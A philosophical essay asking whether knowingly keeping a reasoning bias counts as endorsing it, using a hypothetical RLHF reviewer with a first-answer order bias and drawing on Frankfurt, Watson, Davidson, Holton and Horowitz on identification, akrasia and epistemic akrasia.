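# Does knowingly keeping a reasoning bias amount to endorsing it?

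## What counts as knowing of a bias, keeping it and endorsing it

A cognitive bias is a consistent pattern of error in someone's reasoning. Psychologists have documented many of them since the 1970s, and most people who read about them can recognise one or two of their own. Recognising a bias often doesn't change it, and someone may know that they are overconfident and go on being overconfident. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether carrying on with a known bias is consent, weakness or a sensible way to save effort. The disagreement also matters to AI developers, who train their systems on human judgments and have to decide whether a regular quirk in those judgments reflects what people want or is a mistake.

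A hypothetical reviewer reads two AI answers to each question and marks the better one. A developer then trains a model towards the kind of answer she prefers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A coin toss decides which answer she reads first. After 1,000 comparisons, she finds from her records that she chose the first answer 580 times. A reader unaffected by order should choose it about 500 times, and chance alone would produce a count that far from 500 less than once in a million tries. She accepts that she favours whichever answer she reads first, but continues to read the answers as she always has.

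The coin toss matters because real records rarely rule out other explanations. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released a set of human verdicts on AI answers in which the second answer won 41.6 per cent of the time and the first 36.5 per cent. The raters may have favoured what they had read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The raters' helpfulness scores for each answer lean the same way by about as much, but they do little to show which explanation is right, since the same people had both answers in front of them when they gave the scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor with 40,476 comparisons, has only a slight tilt and leaves the same two explanations open. The reviewer's bias is larger than the tilt in either collection, and she has better evidence for it than the compilers had for a bias in their raters.

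### Biased by what standard?

The figure of 580 is a sign of bias only given the norm that the order of reading should not affect which answer wins. In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly takes objectionable biases to be systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. "Systematic" rules out random error, so a basketball referee who calls fouls haphazardly against both teams is bad at the job but not biased. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Bias* objects with the example of a referee who makes the same wrong call every time, against both teams equally. Kelly's theory counts this referee as biased, but according to the review he is merely incompetent. Kelly's wider usage is more convenient here, because a person can knowingly keep a patterned mistake whatever it is called, so this section uses "bias" to mean a systematic departure of someone's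 reasoning from a stated norm.

A rival usage of "bias" implies no criticism. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) compares Kelly's theory with a functional one, which Johnson helped to develop, where a bias is whatever inclines a mind towards one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above, and could not interpret shading without some such assumption. Kelly also allows an innocuous sense of the word, as when a coin is biased, though *Comments on Kelly* (Berker, 2025) argues that this second sense does not serve the purpose Kelly needs it for. Anyone who says "of course I endorse my biases, I couldn't think without them" is probably using the word in the functional sense, and has not yet said whether they endorse an error.

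People who agree on what "endorse" means can still argue about endorsement when they actually disagree about the norm. Suppose the reviewer's form has no box for "equally good" (Wang and colleagues also made their raters choose). Then ticking the first answer in 160 ties would be enough to produce her 580. Johnson describes Kelly's use of an old example here, Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey ought to pick one, but whether it is biased if it always picks the left bale depends on the norm. Likewise, the reviewer made no mistake in any of the 160 cases if the norm is "choose the better answer", but she departed from the norm systematically if it is "order should have no influence". Her supervisor says that she endorses a bias and she says that she endorses a tie-break, but they could agree on every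 fact about her mind.

Which norm is better may depend on how the developer uses the verdicts. When a coin flip sets the order of the answers, her tie-break helps no particular model and only adds noise. If one company's answers always came first, the same habit would give that company unearned wins.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had a long dispute with Gerd Gigerenzer, partly over what standard to measure judgment against. Kahneman and Tversky used traditional standards of rationality and found systematic error. Gigerenzer looked at how well quick methods serve people in complex environments, and found that they often work well.

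It is hardest to tell whether someone endorses a bias when she accepts the norm it violates. Suppose the reviewer thinks the order of the answers should not matter, but knows that it affects her choices even when the answers are not tied, and sometimes leads her to pass over the better one.

### Knowing the tendency and knowing the case

She can learn from her records how the bias affects the 1,000 comparisons as a whole, but not whether it decided any particular one. If the bias only ever pushes her towards the first answer, then in about 80 of the 580 cases where she chose it, or roughly one in seven, she would otherwise have chosen the second. So each time she picks the first answer, she can be almost certain that she has the bias and still be right to think that it probably didn't decide that verdict. She has general awareness of the bias but lacks case-by-case awareness, which would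 mean knowing which verdicts it decided. Much of what looks like brazenness in people who keep a known bias may come from having only general awareness.

Introspection cannot reveal all of a person's biases. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, trace many failures of self-knowledge to the fact that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness. Johnson compares this to a chess player who can be conscious of every move and still be surprised when an opponent complains that the player always tries to get the queen out early. Kelly, in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, goes further and argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether one is biased.

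People nevertheless seem to trust introspection. In the surveys behind *The bias blind spot*, respondents rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the same asymmetry in preregistered experiments. One explanation they tested is that people rely more on introspection when assessing themselves than when assessing others.

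Presenting the same pair again in the opposite order tests a single case directly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) applies this test to AI models that judge other models' answers. The judges chose the answer in the first slot both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons, and the answer in the second slot both times in 4.2 per cent. In those comparisons, the verdict followed the slot and not the answer. The reviewer could try this on herself, but she would remember the first reading and might choose the same answer again only to be consistent.

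The evidence suggests that people can be fully aware of a bias in a particular case and keep it anyway. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues found that people who acknowledged that their strategy was biased still claimed objectivity for the judgment it produced. Some social psychologists have doubted that anyone can knowingly keep a bias in this way. *We're All Biased We Can Still Make Valid Decisions*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes their argument through someone who lists an ex-partner's faults to feel better about a break-up. On this argument, knowing that the list is one-sided stops the person from believing the conclusion. If that were true in general, nobody could knowingly keep a bias in the strictest sense, and the question of endorsement would hardly arise.

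### Intuition and the check on it

Psychologists often describe judgment with dual-process models, in which a fast, automatic process produces an intuitive answer and a slower, deliberate process can check it. A person may not check the answer, may check and overrule it, or may judge it faulty and keep it anyway. The question of endorsement becomes pressing only in the last case.

Order effects give the model some support. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) set down two similar pieces of bubblegum, one after the other, in front of people at a Boston train station. Those who had to grab one within about a second took the first piece 62 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who had time to think. People with time to think seem to have checked their preference for the first piece, although chance alone would produce a gap of that size between two groups of about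 a hundred people roughly one time in ten.

Slower choices also seem to be subject to order effects. Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration*, had 93 people play a game with pairs of AI partners and then say which partner they preferred. People who chose straight away leaned towards the partner they had met second, while people who filled in a questionnaire before choosing leaned towards the one they had met first. Redesigning the reviewer's form might therefore reverse her bias.

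### Why people keep a bias

Retention means continuing to reason in a biased way after learning of the bias, whatever the cause. At least four causes are worth separating.

Someone who knows she has a bias may be unable to stop it. A 1994 survey by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, which Econlib quotes, found that making people aware of a bias removed it in some studies, while in others people corrected for it too little. Overconfidence seems especially hard to correct. Stich's *Is Man a Rational Animal?* reviews research in which people who said they were 100 per cent sure of their answers to fairly hard questions were right about 80 per cent of the time. Warnings made no significant difference, and neither did offers of money or French champagne for accuracy. The prizes should have helped if people were overconfident only because they weren't making an effort.

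The reviewer might also keep the bias because correcting it takes extra work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes biases as serving a purpose, since the shortcuts behind them trade accuracy for speed. Reading every pair in both orders would double her reading and correct at most 80 verdicts in 1,000, so she might reasonably decide against it.

Or she may lapse. Stich borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, meaning the rules a person has in their head, and performance, meaning what the person does when tired or distracted. The reviewer might adopt a rule of rereading the first answer before she marks the form, then forget it late in the afternoon. Even if she forgets haphazardly, her errors will be systematic, because her old bias returns whenever she doesn't follow the rule.

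Lastly, she may approve. Perhaps she thinks that an answer which wins her over while she is fresh has earned something by it.

All four reviewers could produce the same 580, and another thousand comparisons under the same conditions would not distinguish them, but changing the conditions might. A reminder should help the reviewer who lapses, and extra paid time should help the one who is saving effort. Neither would do much for the one who cannot stop. The one who approves of the bias needs an argument against it. Real people presumably mix these motives and may misreport them.

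### What she might be endorsing

Endorsing a bias means approving of the biased way of reasoning itself, while endorsing its retention means approving of leaving it in place, for instance because correcting it takes too much effort. A reviewer who says "I wish I read evenly, but doing everything twice isn't worth it" endorses only the retention. Asking whether she would accept an effortless, instant and harmless cure separates the two attitudes fairly well. The reviewer who is saving effort would accept it, and the one who approves of the bias would refuse. The reviewer who lapses has endorsed neither the bias nor its retention, and the one who cannot stop need not have endorsed either.

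Whether she is justified is a separate question. Stich quotes a nineteenth-century logic textbook in which Henry Coppée teaches the gambler's fallacy as correct reasoning. Coppée says that if a face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, it becomes more and more likely to come up. He presumably approved of this reasoning after some thought, and most people would say that his approval did not make it sound. A person can also be justified without approving of how they reason. Kelly argues that rationality sometimes requires a person to be biased, even in the pejorative sense. If so, the reviewer could be right to keep her habit even though she dislikes it.

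Endorsing a verdict also differs from endorsing the reasoning behind it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, separate genuine preferences in AI training data from answers that people make up on the spot and from artefacts of how the question was asked. They think that when a rater's choices shift because different legitimate considerations come to mind, the variation may still reflect a weak preference worth learning from. They hold that a model should not learn the pattern when the choices depend on presentation order. That seems right for a rater who cannot stop favouring the first answer, who lapses into it or who does it to save effort. A rater who approved of favouring the first answer would be harder to classify.

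### Four views of the reviewer

Theories of identification, which are about which of a person's attitudes are truly her own, can support the view that she endorses the bias simply by knowing of it and letting it stand. On theories of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment of what is best, she can keep the bias while condemning it. On a view based on reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general rules and particular judgments agree after each has been adjusted to the other, she endorses whatever would remain once she had finished adjusting. On a view drawn from work on ecological rationality, the fit between a simple method of judgment and the environment in which someone uses it, she endorses a shortcut for how well it works.

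Much of the disagreement depends on facts about people. If a bias usually disappears once someone explains it, then people rarely keep one knowingly, and the views rarely conflict. It also matters whether people ever approve of reasoning they admit is faulty, because on the akratic picture they would disown it. And it matters whether they could change, and what it would take, since we can learn little about a person from a bias they have no way to remove.

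## The view that keeping a known bias is endorsing it

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005) that people consent to most of what they find in their own minds, usually without noticing. Unless someone makes a determined effort to dissociate herself from a habit of thought, she has accepted it, "whether with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation", and it counts as hers even if she isn't pleased by it. If he is right, the reviewer who knows that she favours the first answer has endorsed the habit by carrying on as before. Frankfurt took more than thirty years to reach this position and changed his mind at least twice. Only the later versions of his view make doing nothing look like endorsement.

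### Three addicts and three reviewers

Frankfurt set out his first version in a 1971 essay, which Watson reprints in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own criticism of it. People have first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, and desires about those desires. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

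He illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates the craving and tries everything he can think of to beat it. The wanton, Frankfurt's word for someone with no second-order volitions, may plan cleverly how to get the drug but never asks whether he wants the craving to determine what he does. Only the willing addict has made the craving his own. He is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

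Three hypothetical reviewers feel an equally irresistible pull towards the first answer in each pair, and all choose it 580 times in 1,000. The unwilling reviewer wants to judge only on quality. She takes breaks, rereads, and argues for the second answer before she marks the form, but still chooses the first answer 580 times. The wanton reviewer thinks hard about each pair and has seen her own statistics, but she has never thought to ask whether she wants order to affect her choices. The willing reviewer believes that first impressions pick up something that rereading loses, and if her count fell to 500, she would try to raise it again.

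On Frankfurt's 1971 theory, keeping a bias shows very little about whether a reviewer endorses it, since all three reviewers keep the bias and only the willing one endorses it. But the theory also removes inability to change as an excuse. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for taking it, even though he could not stop if he tried. His craving moves him to act both because he is addicted and because he wants it to. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who can't change her bias might still endorse it.

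The comparison with addiction is imperfect. An addict feels the craving as he gives in to it, whereas the reviewer knows only in general that she is biased. Beliefs also need support from evidence in a way that desires don't, and wanting the order of the answers to influence her gives her no reason to think that the first answer is better. Still, Frankfurt discussed thoughts as well as desires. In the 2004 lectures behind his book, he considers an obsessive thought that the sun is about to explode, and argues that such a thought happens to a person and is not what the person really thinks.

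### Watson's objection

Watson questioned why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Suppose the willing reviewer wants first impressions to win. That is one more desire, and she may not care about it, or may have picked it up from a former boss who praised quick decisions. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire needs backing as well, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection, and wrote that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question arises. Watson thought this arbitrary because it only asserts that the regress stops.

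Watson's own account starts from values, which are roughly the principles and ends that a person would, in a cool and honest moment, say define a good and defensible life. He thinks people mostly ask which action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires should win. An attitude can last for years without any support from a person's values. In one of his examples, a person raised to think that divorce is always wrong still recoils from it but no longer sees any justification for staying married. By Watson's standard, the reviewer endorses her habit only if she thinks it is a good way to judge answers, and keeping it is weak evidence that she does. He admits that indoctrination is a problem for both theories, since the citizens of *Brave New World* could pass Frankfurt's test and might pass his.

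The same regress arises in the theory of knowledge, where it bears more directly on a reviewer's verdicts. In *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, Kornblith (2019) finds it in Laurence BonJour's view that a belief is justified only if the believer has reflected on it. Reflection produces a new belief, that the evidence is good enough, and the believer hasn't yet reflected on that new belief.

### From deciding to being satisfied

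Frankfurt conceded that a desire gains no authority merely from being about another desire. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), which Rostbøll quotes at length in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), Frankfurt tried to end the regress of desires about desires by appealing to a decision. He compared this to checking a sum. Someone could keep checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once he has no doubts left and believes that any further accurate check would agree. Likewise, Frankfurt argued, a person can settle which desire she wants to act on, and by deciding without reservation she makes it her own.

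This works badly for a known bias. The man doing the sum stops because he expects another check to give the same answer. But the reviewer expects an unbiased check of her 580 verdicts to overturn about 80 of them, so if she thinks order shouldn't matter, she can't commit to the whole set without reservation. She can still decide, as a policy, to keep reading as she does. That would endorse keeping the bias, but it takes an actual decision, which I suspect most people with a known bias never make.

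Rostbøll, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, also objects that people sometimes make decisions they don't identify with. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt accordingly replaced decision with satisfaction. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) quotes his definition of satisfaction as a state of the whole mind "constituted just by the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A satisfied person doesn't have to believe, feel or decide anything in particular, and may even accept that her state could be better. The regress stops because satisfaction isn't a further attitude that would itself need endorsing.

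Suppose a reviewer reads statistics that show her bias, thinks about them for an evening, isn't bothered by them, and goes back to work. On this view, she endorses her bias.

1. She has stepped back from the habit and considered it, so she isn't a wanton about it.
2. Having considered it, she has no inclination to change it.
3. Someone with no inclination to change her state is satisfied with it.
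4. A person identifies with whatever she is satisfied with after reflection.
5. To identify with a way of reasoning is to endorse it.

If all five hold, she endorses the bias without ever having said yes to it.

The fourth step goes further than Frankfurt did in 1992. As Rostbøll quotes him, a person identifies with a desire only if she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is also satisfied with that higher-order desire. A reviewer who simply isn't bothered by her bias may have no such higher-order desire, so her satisfaction would not be enough. Frankfurt's 2004 lectures do support the step, because there he treats identification as the default condition, which people leave only by resisting something in themselves.

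The fifth step fails if endorsing means approving. In the passage that Peeters quotes, Frankfurt denies that a satisfied person must approve of her state, regard it as satisfactory or even intend to leave it as it is. So the contented reviewer might endorse neither the bias nor its retention. Frankfurt's argument can show that the bias belongs to her, so she can't disown it as a kind of mental twitch and has to answer for its effect on her verdicts. But she can accept that the bias is hers and still think it a fault.

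### Behaviour that survives analysis

In work from 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa offers a test that doesn't depend on ranking anyone's desires. He counts behaviour as rational for a person if they would keep it after having it analysed for them. Experimenters have run versions of this test on real choices. In the reviewer's case, an analyst could show her the 580, explain why order shouldn't matter and see whether she wants to change. If she doesn't, her behaviour is rational for her by Gilboa's criterion, which may suggest that she also endorses it.

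I think it is a mistake to equate keeping a known bias with endorsing it. "Keep" has to mean something like "not want to change", or the reviewer who can't stop would pass Gilboa's test too. Even on that reading, the test passes the reviewer who leaves her bias alone because a second reading would take too much work, though she would be glad to be rid of it. Henry Coppée, who taught the gambler's fallacy in his logic textbook, might have listened to a lecture on probability and gone on teaching it, and he would pass as well. Gilboa could accept that result, since being rational for Coppée is different from being right about dice. Everyone who passes stands by what they do, but some approve of it and others only prefer it to the alternatives.

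It does have one advantage over Frankfurt's accounts, since it covers people who have never thought about the matter. It requires only that they would keep the behaviour if someone explained it to them. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, defends a similar conditional test for beliefs in reply to Kornblith. On his view, a justified belief is one that would survive reflection by an idealised version of the believer with the same evidence, whether or not anybody actually reflects on it. Gilboa's test instead concerns the person as she is, including her blind spots.

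### Whether reflection can be trusted

All of this depends heavily on what the reviewer concludes when she reflects, and Kornblith doubts that people reflect well. When people examine one of their own beliefs, evidence for it comes to mind more easily than evidence against it. Reflection therefore tends to make them more confident without making them more accurate. If the same holds for habits of judgment, a reviewer who reflects on her bias is likely to see it more favorably than she did before.

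Experiments on "choice blindness" add to the doubt about the reasons people give for their choices. Experimenters ask people to choose between two options, such as strawberry and grape jam, and then ask some of them why they chose the one they had turned down. Kornblith reports that very few notice the switch. The rest explain the choice they never made as fluently and sincerely as other people explain their real ones, even when the experimenters control for inattention, indifference and a wish to please. Similarly, a reviewer who says that first impressions catch something may have come up with that reason only when asked.

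Kornblith also borrows a point from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. A man who skips cake, telling himself that it looks delicious but he must stick to his diet, could be a sensible dieter or could have anorexia and be starving himself. So we can't tell from the willing reviewer's account of herself, however sincere, whether she approves of her habit or is making excuses for one she couldn't drop.

These doubts weaken the 1987 account more than the 1992 one. The 1987 account relies on a decision, which is only as good as the thinking behind it, while the 1992 account relies on satisfaction, which depends on what a person is inclined to do. Someone could test that inclination by making a change easy and seeing whether she takes any interest. But Frankfurt still needs reflection to distinguish a satisfied person from a wanton.

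### People who have given up and people who never asked

Peeters, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, objects that a lack of resistance may come from depression, boredom or laziness. After five years of failure, the unwilling reviewer might stop trying and lose any inclination to change because she expects nothing to work. Her opinion of the bias would be the same, but under the 1992 definition she would have gone from fighting it to being satisfied with it.

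Frankfurt accepts this, since weary resignation is one of his two forms of consent. He can say that she has stopped treating the bias as foreign to her and now accepts it as her own. In the lectures, he also holds that people aren't responsible for the continuation of a tendency, however they acquired it, if they renounce it and struggle conscientiously to keep it from affecting their conduct, even if they fail. But requiring them to keep struggling seems too harsh, because people can stop resisting something they can't change without consenting to it.

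The verdict also fits poorly with Frankfurt's aim, because giving up is very passive. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* describes that aim as shifting discussions of autonomy towards avoiding passivity in how people care about what they care about.

A reviewer who knows her statistics but has never wondered whether to do anything about them raises a different problem, because she too has no inclination to change. Rostbøll argues that if satisfaction means having no such inclination, the free person is almost identical to the wanton, and that it matters how she came to be satisfied. Frankfurt's reply, as Peeters quotes it, is that this absence must not be "wantonly unselfconscious". Peeters asks how an absence can be reflective when satisfaction consists in doing nothing at all.

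A fair answer to Peeters is that the reflection can come first and the absence can follow from it. That fits the reviewer who spent an evening on her statistics, but it fits the one who never asked only if reflection requires very little. In the lectures, Frankfurt allows that a person's responses to herself need not be especially thoughtful and may come quickly and without full awareness. If so, reading the number and shrugging might be enough to count as reflection, and very little would separate this second reviewer from the wanton.

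### When silence counts as consent

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about consent to government. John Locke held that anyone who so much as travels a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even if others carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Silence seems to count as consent only when a person knows there is something to dissent from and could dissent without too much hardship.

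Under these conditions, most of the reviewers haven't consented. The one who can't stop had no way of dissenting by changing, and the one who never asked didn't see that there was a question. Whether the reviewer who is saving effort has consented depends on how much effort correction would take. The strongest case for tacit consent is the reviewer who knows about the bias, has thought about it, and could easily change but doesn't bother. Even so, a committee member who silently lets a proposal through has agreed to its passing and may still think it a poor proposal. Similarly, tacit consent could show that this reviewer endorses keeping the bias, but not that she endorses the bias itself.

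A real chance to refuse matters when other people infer endorsement from inaction. Frankfurt's willing addict is not a counterexample, even though he could never have stopped and seems to endorse his craving. He wants the craving and would work to keep it, so others don't have to infer his endorsement from inaction. Open endorsement can mean something even when refusing would have changed nothing.

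Frankfurt could answer that the reviewer can always dissent inwardly, as the unwilling addict does. But if disapproval alone is enough, the reviewer who gave up after five years is still dissenting, and Frankfurt was wrong to say that resignation is consent. If she also has to keep struggling, dissent is again a burden, and in her case the struggle achieves nothing.

Frankfurt's view is more plausible for someone who could succeed in dropping the bias. Suppose a reviewer thinks her habit is wrong and could easily drop it, but keeps it anyway. Frankfurt would have to say that she has consented to it, but she would more likely say that she keeps failing to do what she thinks best.

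## The view that one can keep a bias against one's own judgment

Suppose the reviewer decides that reading each pair a second time, in the opposite order, is worth the extra work. She has the time and nothing stops her, but she reads each pair only once and is annoyed with herself. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own judgment about what is best to do. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Weakness of Will* points out that a "better judgment" in this sense is only a judgment about which option is better overall, and may be foolish. If akrasia is possible, someone can keep a known bias on purpose and still be against it.

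Unlike the reviewer who is saving effort, the akratic reviewer does not think that a single reading is the best choice overall. She also differs from the one who lapses, because she remembers her rule and agrees with it as she breaks it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is not akratic on most accounts, since a craving he can't resist leaves him no free choice.

### Davidson's two judgments

Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denied that anyone acts this way. The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained in a 1970 essay why it is puzzling. He set out three claims that each look true but seem inconsistent together:

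1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she does either intentionally.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do the first, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better.

The first two claims imply that a reviewer who thinks it better to reread wants to reread more than to mark the form now, and so she rereads. The third implies that she sometimes doesn't. Davidson kept all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. One is the conditional, all-things-considered judgment that rereading is better relative to everything the reviewer knows. He compared such judgments to evidence about the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely and a red sky at night makes it unlikely, and both can be true without settling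 whether it will rain. The other is the unconditional judgment she needs in order to act, such as that marking the form now is better.

A rational person bases her unconditional judgment on everything she knows. According to lecture notes on Davidson from MIT OpenCourseWare, an akratic person bases hers on only some of what she knows, for example that it is late and the first answer looked fine. She reasons badly, but she doesn't contradict herself. She also never acts against her unconditional judgment, because that judgment is her intention.

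Davidson's akratic reviewer judges, in a way, in favour of what she does, but that isn't enough for endorsement. If it were, people would endorse everything they did on purpose, and we could no longer use the word to distinguish a reviewer who thinks first impressions should prevail from one who is annoyed with herself. The akratic reviewer's all-things-considered judgment is a better guide to what she approves of, and it is against the habit.

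A reviewer might conclude, unconditionally, that she should reread this pair now, and still tick the box. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that Davidson's account leaves such an action wholly unexplained, and that he seems to have thought it impossible. Other philosophers, including Alfred Mele and David Pears, have written at length about actions like this. If such cases occur, they are the clearest examples of keeping a bias without endorsing it, since the reviewer makes no judgment, conditional or unconditional, in favour of what she does.

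### Breaking a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks weakness of will is different from akrasia. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he considers treating it as a failure to persist in one's resolutions. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* quotes his fuller definition, by which a weak-willed person unreasonably revises a resolution in response to the inclinations it was supposed to defeat.

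Someone can be akratic without being weak-willed in Holton's sense. *What in the world is weakness of will?* gives the example of a smoker who sincerely admits that it isn't best for her to keep smoking but never plans to quit, so she has no resolution to break. Someone can also be weak-willed without being akratic. Suppose a reviewer resolves on Monday to read every pair twice, but by Thursday afternoon she is tired and decides that second readings are a waste of time. When she skips one, she isn't akratic, because by then she thinks skipping is best, but she is weak-willed, because the resolution was meant to guard against tiredness.

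If her supervisor asks her on Thursday, she will say she endorses leaving the bias in place. On Monday she would have said the opposite, and by next Monday she may be back to that view. Holton thinks temptation often works this way, by changing what a person judges best. So what people say about a habit while giving in to it is poor evidence of whether they endorse keeping it.

Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, replies that akrasia is the more basic failure and what Holton describes is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. This fits the reviewer's case well, because she would have had no reason to make a resolution on Monday if she had expected to do what she thought best.

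### Whether anyone believes akratically

Reading once and ticking a box are actions, but a reasoning bias also affects what the reviewer believes. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while judging that one's evidence does not support it. David Owens argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2002) that this never happens. For it to happen, a person's beliefs would have to be able to diverge from her judgments about what is reasonable to believe, and she would have to form the divergent beliefs freely and deliberately. *Disclaiming epistemic akrasia* (2020) calls similar requirements the judgment condition and the control condition.

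Owens thinks that people's beliefs can diverge from their judgments about what they should believe, but that people don't form beliefs freely. He contrasts believing with guessing. A quiz contestant who is running out of time can decide to guess, and can even pick an answer she thinks is a bad bet. She can't decide in the same way to believe it.

Owens's argument does little to weaken the view that people can keep a bias they disown. If the reviewer's belief goes against her own judgment of what is reasonable, she hasn't approved of it, whether or not she could control it. If she can't control it, she is more like the reviewer who can't stop. Ticking a box is also closer to guessing than to believing. She has to choose an answer even when she has no firm belief about which is better, so she can choose freely and against her judgment.

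*Epistemic akrasia and epistemic virtue*, by the philosopher Christopher Hookway, offers another way to keep akrasia in the explanation. Inquiry is an activity, and people can carry out activities akratically, so they can presumably inquire akratically too. On this account, the reviewer goes wrong when she skips the second reading, whatever she then comes to believe.

Other philosophers deny that a person's beliefs can diverge from their judgments about what to believe. Chislenko (2016), in *Intention and Normative Belief*, replies that these philosophers assume what they set out to prove.

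### The sleepy detective

Even if people can believe against their own judgment, Horowitz (2014) argues in *Evidence as a guide to truth* that doing so is usually irrational. Her main example is Sam, a police detective looking for a jewel thief. After a night studying codes, photographs and letters, he concludes that Lucy did it, and he has read the evidence correctly. He phones his partner, Alex, who says that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine of the last ten times, so his evidence probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt. Sam has good reason to trust Alex.

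"Level-splitting" is the view that Sam should stay confident that Lucy is the thief while also accepting that his evidence probably doesn't show it. He could instead dismiss the warning or become less sure about Lucy.

Horowitz objects that someone with both beliefs can draw absurd conclusions from them. If Sam believes that Lucy is guilty and that his evidence doesn't support her guilt, he can infer that he was lucky to reach the truth and that his evidence is misleading. But Alex warned him about his tiredness, and said nothing to suggest that the clues were deceptive. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Higher-Order Evidence* explains that the objection gets worse if Sam does this every night, because he could treat all his conclusions as correct, add them up into a superb track record, and decide that he was never impaired.

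Leon replies in *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?* that Sam needn't think his evidence is misleading. He could have no opinion about that, or he could become less confident that Lucy is guilty. Neither option helps level-splitting much. If he becomes much less confident, he has given up the belief that made him akratic. If he has no opinion, he still holds two beliefs and refuses to draw the obvious conclusion from them.

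Horowitz's argument is about rationality, but if she is right about Sam, it also supports the view that people can keep a bias without endorsing it. Sam fails by his own standard, so he must accept a standard that counts against his belief.

The reviewer is probably never in Sam's position, though, because order decided only about 80 of her 580 verdicts for the first answer. For any one of the 580, she can believe that the first answer was better and that she would probably have chosen it without the bias. Even if she had picked the first answer all 1,000 times, order would have decided only about half of her verdicts, because she would have chosen the first answer about 500 times without the bias. So if her judgment is otherwise sound, learning of the bias never makes a particular verdict more likely to be wrong than right. She thinks her practice of reading each pair only once is wrong,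 so her akrasia, if she has any, concerns what she does.

### The dartboard and other exceptions

Horowitz allows that akratic belief is rational in some unusual cases. In one, a player throws a dart at a large blank board, where it can land only on the points of a grid. She can see roughly where it landed, but she might confuse its position with any of the four neighbouring points. If it lands on a point near the middle, she knows only that it is on that point or one of its four neighbours. Horowitz considers the claim that the dart is on one of the neighbours, and calls this claim Ring.

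If the five points are equally likely, the player should be 80 per cent confident of Ring. But if the dart were on one of those neighbours, she would be choosing between a different set of five points, and only one of them would make Ring true. Her evidence would then make Ring only 20 per cent likely. So she should also be 80 per cent confident that her evidence makes Ring unlikely.

Horowitz explains the exception by saying that evidence is normally "truth-guiding", meaning it usually supports true claims. The player's evidence about Ring is instead "falsity-guiding", because among the positions the player can't rule out, her evidence supports Ring only when Ring is false. Sam has no reason to think his clues work like that.

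Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, find cases that this explanation doesn't cover. In one, a pointer can stop at any of 100 numbered points on a circle. It is at 10, but the observer can tell only that it is between 8 and 12 inclusive. The claim that it is at 8, 10, 12 or 14 is true, and it is 60 per cent likely on the observer's evidence, because three of the five possible positions would make it true. But if the pointer were at 8, 9 or 11, the observer's evidence would make the claim only 40 per cent likely. So it is also 60 per cent likely that the evidence makes the claim unlikely. The evidence isn't generally deceptive, since it favours the right answer in four of the five possible positions.

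These puzzles come from the limits of eyesight and don't look much like a reasoning bias. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia: No Apology Required* offers closer cases. He agrees with Horowitz about Anya, a medical resident who has been awake for 30 hours, knows she miscalculates drug doses when tired, and stays confident in a dose she has just worked out. But he thinks two philosophy students can be both rational and akratic.

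Berto, for example, knows of a drug that makes people judge valid arguments invalid and invalid arguments valid, and he believes he has taken it. When an argument seems valid to him, he rationally concludes that it is probably invalid. He also accepts a theory of rationality on which somebody in his position, looking at an invalid argument, ought to believe that it is valid. So he thinks his belief is irrational, but this gives him no reason to doubt that it is true.

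The other student, Chitra, has come to accept her professors' view that only deduction can make a belief rational. She is still sure that her sandwich will nourish her, as all her earlier sandwiches did. Her professors agree that such beliefs are generally accurate but deny that they are rational.

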